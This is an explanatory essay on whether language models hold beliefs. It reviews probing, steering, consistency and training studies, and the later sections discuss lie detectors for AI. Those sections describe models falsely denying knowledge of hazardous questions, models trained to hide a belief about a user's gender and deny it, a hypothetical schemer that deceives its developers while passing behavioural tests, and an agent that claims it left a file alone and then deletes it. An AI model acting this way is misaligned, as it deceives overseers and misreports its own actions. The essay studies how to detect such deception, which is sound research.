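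Smolin and Wilder then assumed that the model has one degree of belief, *z*, for each case, and that its probability of saying yes to decision *j* is

$$\Pr(\text{yes}_j) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}\right)$$

σ again maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and α and β depend on the decision but not on the case. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief that the patient is ill can only make the model more likely to screen. Some restriction like this is necessary because, with a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any behaviour.

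They estimated *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the single number *z* accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models. Replacing *z* with two numbers brought no detectable improvement.

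For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind. But it doesn't locate a belief inside the network, because Smolin and Wilder calculated *z* from the answers and leave open whether anything in the activations corresponds to it. A medical risk calculator that turned a patient's profile into one score, then expressed that score as a percentage, a recommendation or a bet, would pass the same test, and we could find the score by reading its program. In a language model, one activation pattern might encode *z*, or the model might produce consistent answers through 16 different computations.

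Since the prompts were separate, no single instance gave all 16 answers. The instances shared only the weights and the description of the case, so what *z* describes seems to belong to the model's response to that case more than to any one instance.

But instances can diverge once they start to reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variation between answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

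For example, suppose the answers after one piece of reasoning are 0.2 and 0.4, and the answers after another are 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, and the difference between them accounts for half of the total variance. The other half is variation among answers that follow the *same* reasoning, so it shouldn't be called the model's share. This calculation can't measure what all the instances have in common, because it uses only the differences between answers to one case.

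In a second test, which is more informative about this, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually not as well as they predicted other answers that followed the same reasoning. So an instance that has thought about whether Jamie is the werewolf may have its own view, but one that tends to resemble other instances' views.

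### Learning a belief in one role and keeping it in another

If a belief belongs only to a role, it should disappear when the model stops playing that role. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each trained version was given about 340 reactions, written as if by someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions rarely named the belief. During training, the prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

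The researchers then used a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. They took the model's answer to be the reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length. On kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered, such as how the model explained an event or coped with it, the share of answers matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%.

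Next they removed the prompt about the counsellor, and in a third setting they told the model it was a helpful assistant. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the model chose the trained belief more often than chance among replies with the same positive or negative tone. Twenty of those combinations tested whether the belief carried over from the original setting to another, and in them the shift was 44–88% as large as in the original.

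The trained belief therefore persisted outside the role in which the model learned it, although its strength varied with the setting. The test was mild because neither new setting had the model play a character whose opinion of itself contradicted the trained belief. A model trained to think itself incapable might still play a boastful surgeon convincingly. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether the belief would survive a long conversation or evidence against it.

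The training also changed how the models answered factual questions. On questions that both could answer correctly, versions trained on "incapable" said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as versions trained on "capable". That looks like the effect of a belief about oneself. But the models' judgements about other people changed by similar amounts, even about someone who never appeared in the training, so the models may have learned a general view of people.

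Some of the shift may also have been a tendency to produce certain sentences whatever the situation. When the researchers subtracted how probable each reply already was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. A person who feels incapable may say so in many situations, but we'd expect the belief to show more when they face something difficult.

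Wu and colleagues also reproduced the changes in behaviour without training, by describing the belief in the prompt, in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Within a conversation, then, a model with such a prompt can behave much like one with altered weights. In a new conversation without the prompt, only the model with altered weights would still be unusually ready to say "I don't know".

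## What can be concluded from reading a network's internal states?

A prompt can make a model as ready to say "I don't know" as a change to its weights can, so a probe might give the same reading in both cases. Both readings may correctly reflect what the model is representing or judging, but they can't show whether the same state would return in a new conversation.

Every kind of evidence about a model's states has gaps, and they fall in different places:

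| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's reading | The activations carry information that goes with the claim's truth. | Whether the model uses the information, as a representation requires. Whether it judges the claim true or is following a story. Whether the reading would recur in a new conversation. |
| Successful steering | Later layers respond to the direction, so the pattern is more likely to be a representation. | Whether the direction marks a judgment, a tone or the expected answer. Anything about lasting belief, since the weights stay the same. |
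| An edit to the weights | The changed weights affect what the model will say in new conversations, so they bear on lasting belief. | Whether those weights held the old fact, and whether it is still there. Whether the model takes the new claim to be true or only repeats it. Which states are active during an answer. |
| A traced circuit | Certain states led to this answer. If swapping them changes the answer as expected, they probably represent what they seem to. | Whether the model takes their content to be true. Whether it would use the same route for another prompt. Where the weights store the fact. |
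| Consistent behaviour | The model has a lasting disposition, which on some accounts is a belief. | Which inner states produce the behaviour, and whether any of them represents the claim. Whether the model is sincere. |

A researcher can close some of the gaps in the evidence by combining methods. Suppose a probe classifies "kangaroos are marsupials" as true, shifting the model's internal state along the probe's direction changes the answers the model gives about pouches, and both results recur in new conversations with different wording. An accident of the probe's training data might explain the first result, but it is unlikely to explain all three. The direction could still track what belongs in a good answer instead of what the model takes to be true, so the researcher would need to test cases where these differ.

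A failed probe supports a much weaker conclusion than a successful one. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly on Othello-GPT, although the network encoded the same information in another form.

### What a thought log would record

These methods mostly test one claim at a time. Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, propositional interpretability, which means explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The central challenge is to build a thought log, a running record of those attitudes. In Chalmers's chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgment, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A fuller log would also show which attitudes were reasons for others and which mechanisms produced them.

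A complete log of standing beliefs may be endless. If you believe that kangaroos are marsupials, you arguably also believe that kangaroos are marsupials or Paris is in Japan, and any other claim could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments or the most significant attitudes, or letting researchers search for the attitudes that interest them. A log of active judgments would leave out nearly everything the system believes. Searching suits standing beliefs better, but a safety researcher might not think to search for an unexpected goal.

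Current tools are also better at finding concepts than propositions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a network that redescribes activations using a few of millions of features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But a feature for the bridge could be active whether the model represents that the bridge is in San Francisco or that it isn't in London. Another feature was active when the model flattered people. You can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery in mind, so that feature may mark what the model is doing rather than what it is thinking about.

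Jiahai Feng and colleagues have partly extended probing from concepts to propositions. A text saying that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru activates the same four concepts as a text saying that Greg lives in Peru and Anna lives in Italy. To distinguish them, Feng and colleagues use one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. The third works because concepts that belong together have similar values in one part of the network's activation space. The method can therefore recover the proposition "Greg lives in Italy". However, it covers only a few kinds of fact, and it doesn't identify the network's attitude to the proposition. The network could be taking it as true, supposing it for the sake of argument or following a novel about Greg.

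Researchers can keep such a log without first deciding whether the system has a mind, because the entries can be what Chalmers calls generalized attitudes, which include a thermostat's states. For the same reason, an entry labelled "judgment" is not evidence of a mind. Determining whether any of these states is mental is a separate project, which Chalmers calls mentalistic interpretability.

### Belief or acceptance?

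In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that much of this research looks for attitudes at the wrong level. Researchers typically pick out an inner state and call it a belief if it has the features that beliefs should have, such as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Friedman and Duede object that states other than beliefs could have the same features, so this method is too fragile without tests of behaviour across many contexts.

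Their main example is acceptance. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, you accept something if you take it as a basis for action, whether or not you believe it. A cook who is nearly sure that a sauce contains no nuts may still assume it does when a guest has a nut allergy. Like a belief, this assumption guides what the cook does and has to fit with the rest of the cook's plans. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, so the cook drops the assumption once the guest goes home. The cook's belief doesn't change when the guest leaves, but it would if the cook noticed peanut oil on the label.

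A language model working as an agent might similarly treat a database as live, and refuse to delete it, without believing that it is live. Friedman and Duede argue that existing probes are far too coarse to distinguish treating a statement as true from believing it. A probe that separates true statements from false ones would show, at best, that the model treats "the database is live" like other statements it relies on. To find out whether the model believes the statement, a researcher would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, keeping one fixed while changing the other.

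They therefore want researchers to start from what models do in conversations with different prompts, tools and amounts of earlier text. The tests should be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. They follow John Krakauer and colleagues, who made a similar case in neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists used to study these fish by applying signals to the whole body. Then they watched the fish hunt and realised that signals from prey cover a much smaller area. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

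The fish are a good argument for studying behaviour, but the mechanism was inside them, and the scientists used behaviour to work out where to look for it. Friedman and Duede allow that internal methods may produce important results, but think these methods won't provide the whole or even the largest part of the explanation. A researcher could vary the stakes and read a probe each time, though Friedman and Duede point out that designing the data would be a research task in itself. So acceptance is a strong objection to inferring belief from probe readings on isolated statements, but a much weaker objection to reading activations at all.

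Varying the stakes works for the cook, who isn't hiding anything, but the best reply from researchers who study internal states concerns a system that is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the worry that a sufficiently capable schemer, a system that deceives its developers to pursue its own goals, would behave almost exactly like an honest one. Tests of behaviour then wouldn't be severe by Friedman and Duede's own standard, because the hypothesis that the system is honest could pass them even if it were false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, add that a single dangerous action may look like a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be a better reason to expect more harm.

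Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point, quoted by Friedman and Duede, that we have little behavioural evidence about language models compared with people, but "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". However, researchers can read every number inside a model without knowing what the numbers mean. To interpret them, they train probes on labelled examples, and the labels usually come from what a model says or does. Internal access can therefore make up for the lack of behavioural evidence only if probes that work where behaviour is informative also work where it isn't.

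The two kinds of evidence can also disagree, which is a reason to collect both. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.3 70B on the character and worldview of each of several historical figures. They trained another version in a way that makes a model broadly malicious, much as training on insecure code did to GPT-4o. When they challenged false claims that they had inserted as the models' own statements, the historical versions defended 62% of them and the malicious version 56%. But training raised a truth probe's score for the historical figures' false beliefs by only 0.12 of the distance between typical falsehoods and typical truths. In the malicious version, the score for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 of that distance. The comparison is rough because the claims differed, but how firmly a model defended false claims was a poor guide to how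 the probe scored them.

### What a lie detector has to find

To lie is to say something you believe to be false. A language model's statement is therefore a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model has, and this applies both to the statements a lie detector flags and to the examples of lies that researchers use to test it. If a model outputs that Lima is in Chile because it learned this incorrectly, the statement is a mistake rather than a lie, and the detector should not flag it.

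In 2025 Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, grouped into seven datasets. They took a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better than guessing on most of these datasets.

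In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, such as ones about biological weapons, that they had answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, so it rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 88% of the time.

A low score may mean that the activations lack the information or that the probe detects the wrong thing. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar score of 0.14 with an ordinary probe on a Mistral model, but 0.94 with one trained on half of this dataset and tested on the other half. The higher score could mean that the model's activations distinguish the lies and the first probe missed the difference, but the second probe may have learned little more than the wording. In Llama's part of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge.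 Al Zami and colleagues calculated that checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations.

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for this by comparing only answers with identical wording. In Llama's part of the dataset, "I do not know the answer." occurs 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest reply. To find a direction for knowledge, they used 60 questions with well-known answers and 60 that nobody could answer, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly did so in a third, and failed in the fourth.

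That is better evidence of a detector failure, at least for two or three models. Their activations differ depending on whether they know the answer, so a false denial of knowledge contradicts their internal state, and the standard probe missed it. But the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so the direction could partly reflect differences between the questions.

Probes can also respond to whether an answer follows instructions rather than whether it is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked for the answer to sums such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.4, meaning they tended to rate answers like "[11]" as truer than answers like "(13)".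 The remaining probe did well on this test but was badly wrong on others.

They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, half as a normal assistant and half in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the two halves well, but they may have been detecting the role-play instruction. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same instruction, the score of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33 in Llama. A new probe scored 0.98. Its training included questions with an instruction to answer falsely, so following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. The new probe read activations from the same model, so the earlier failures were due to the probes and not to missing information in the activations.

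Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say. This is sensible for safety, since a model playing a flat-earther can mislead a user whatever its internal states are. But the definition itself makes the default assistant's belief the one that counts. The new probe's success shows that the assistant's view can still be read from the model's internal states during role-play, but not that the model is insincere in the role.

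### When there may be no belief to contradict

Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. When they instead gave it fictional roles, such as a secret agent, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. "Pretend you are Qwen" also had a different effect from "You are Qwen". They conclude that "You are Qwen" probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would wrongly blame a lie detector for missing it. Liars' Bench includes a related dataset in which models try to convince users of something false about themselves, so some of its labels could be wrong for the same reason.

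Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it has a belief to hide. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, they found little evidence of a belief behind the false statements, which may have been reflexes. For example, one model was supposed to believe its user was a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

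They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. They asked one model to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, and it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The hidden belief about gender also affected tasks outside the training material, where the two versions of Qwen they used acted on it in 60% and 78% of cases.

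Detectors did badly on these models too. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81–0.85 on lies induced by prompts and 0.50–0.65 on these models. A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. When they gave a model the gender secret in a prompt instead of through training, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" scored 0.85. So training seems to have caused that probe's difficulty, though a trained belief could also be less stable than one in a prompt.

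Better test cases won't be easy to make. To show that a model is lying, researchers first have to show what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Their test cases will therefore tend to be models whose beliefs show up somewhere, in written reasoning or in French adjectives, and a detector that catches those models may miss one that hides its beliefs everywhere. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors may still be useful as one tool among several, but they don't think anyone could use them to claim, with 95% confidence, that a model doesn't believe it has some dangerous goal.

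### Drop the word, revise it or keep it?

Because "belief" fits network states so awkwardly, researchers could stop using the word, and many of their results would still hold. Friedman and Duede note that Geng and colleagues' main finding, that long conversations change what models say and choose, holds whether or not the models believe anything. A researcher can also report that a probe's score fell without saying that a belief weakened. But lies are hard to describe without some notion of what the model takes to be true, because a researcher could then detect false statements but couldn't tell lies from mistakes.

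Chalmers prefers to revise the word "belief". There are probably several notions close to belief (belief₁, belief₂ and so on). He thinks disputes over which is *really* belief are partly about words. Researchers can define the notions they need and improve them as they learn more. Sturgeon and colleagues do something like this when they use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe readings and behaviour.

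Readers risk carrying the usual implications of "belief", some of them moral, over to the new notion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that almost all the theories it considers suggest that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs and desires.

But these theories set quite different conditions for belief. If someone gives moral weight to beliefs and desires, their moral argument has to use "belief" in the same sense as the experiment. Few people would give moral weight to the generalized attitudes of a thermostat.

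The third option is to reserve "belief" for the behaviour of the whole system, as Smith and colleagues do. They follow Dennett's interpretationism, so an inner representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary. On this view, a probe's reading is evidence about what the model believes, and it can be wrong, as a blood test can be wrong about a disease.

The everyday word "belief" is useful mainly because it helps us predict what someone will do next, but it is harder to apply to language models than to animals. We can infer from a dog's behavior that it believes there is food on the table because we know it wants food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, and in a chat it does little except talk, so there are few actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that work as agents, whose actions can be checked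 against what they say. For example, a coding agent might say it has left a file alone and then delete it.

Keeping the word "belief" in this sense also means accepting some vagueness. If you say that you left your keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether you believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the flat. A thought log that recorded this belief as an exact sentence would be more precise than the belief itself.
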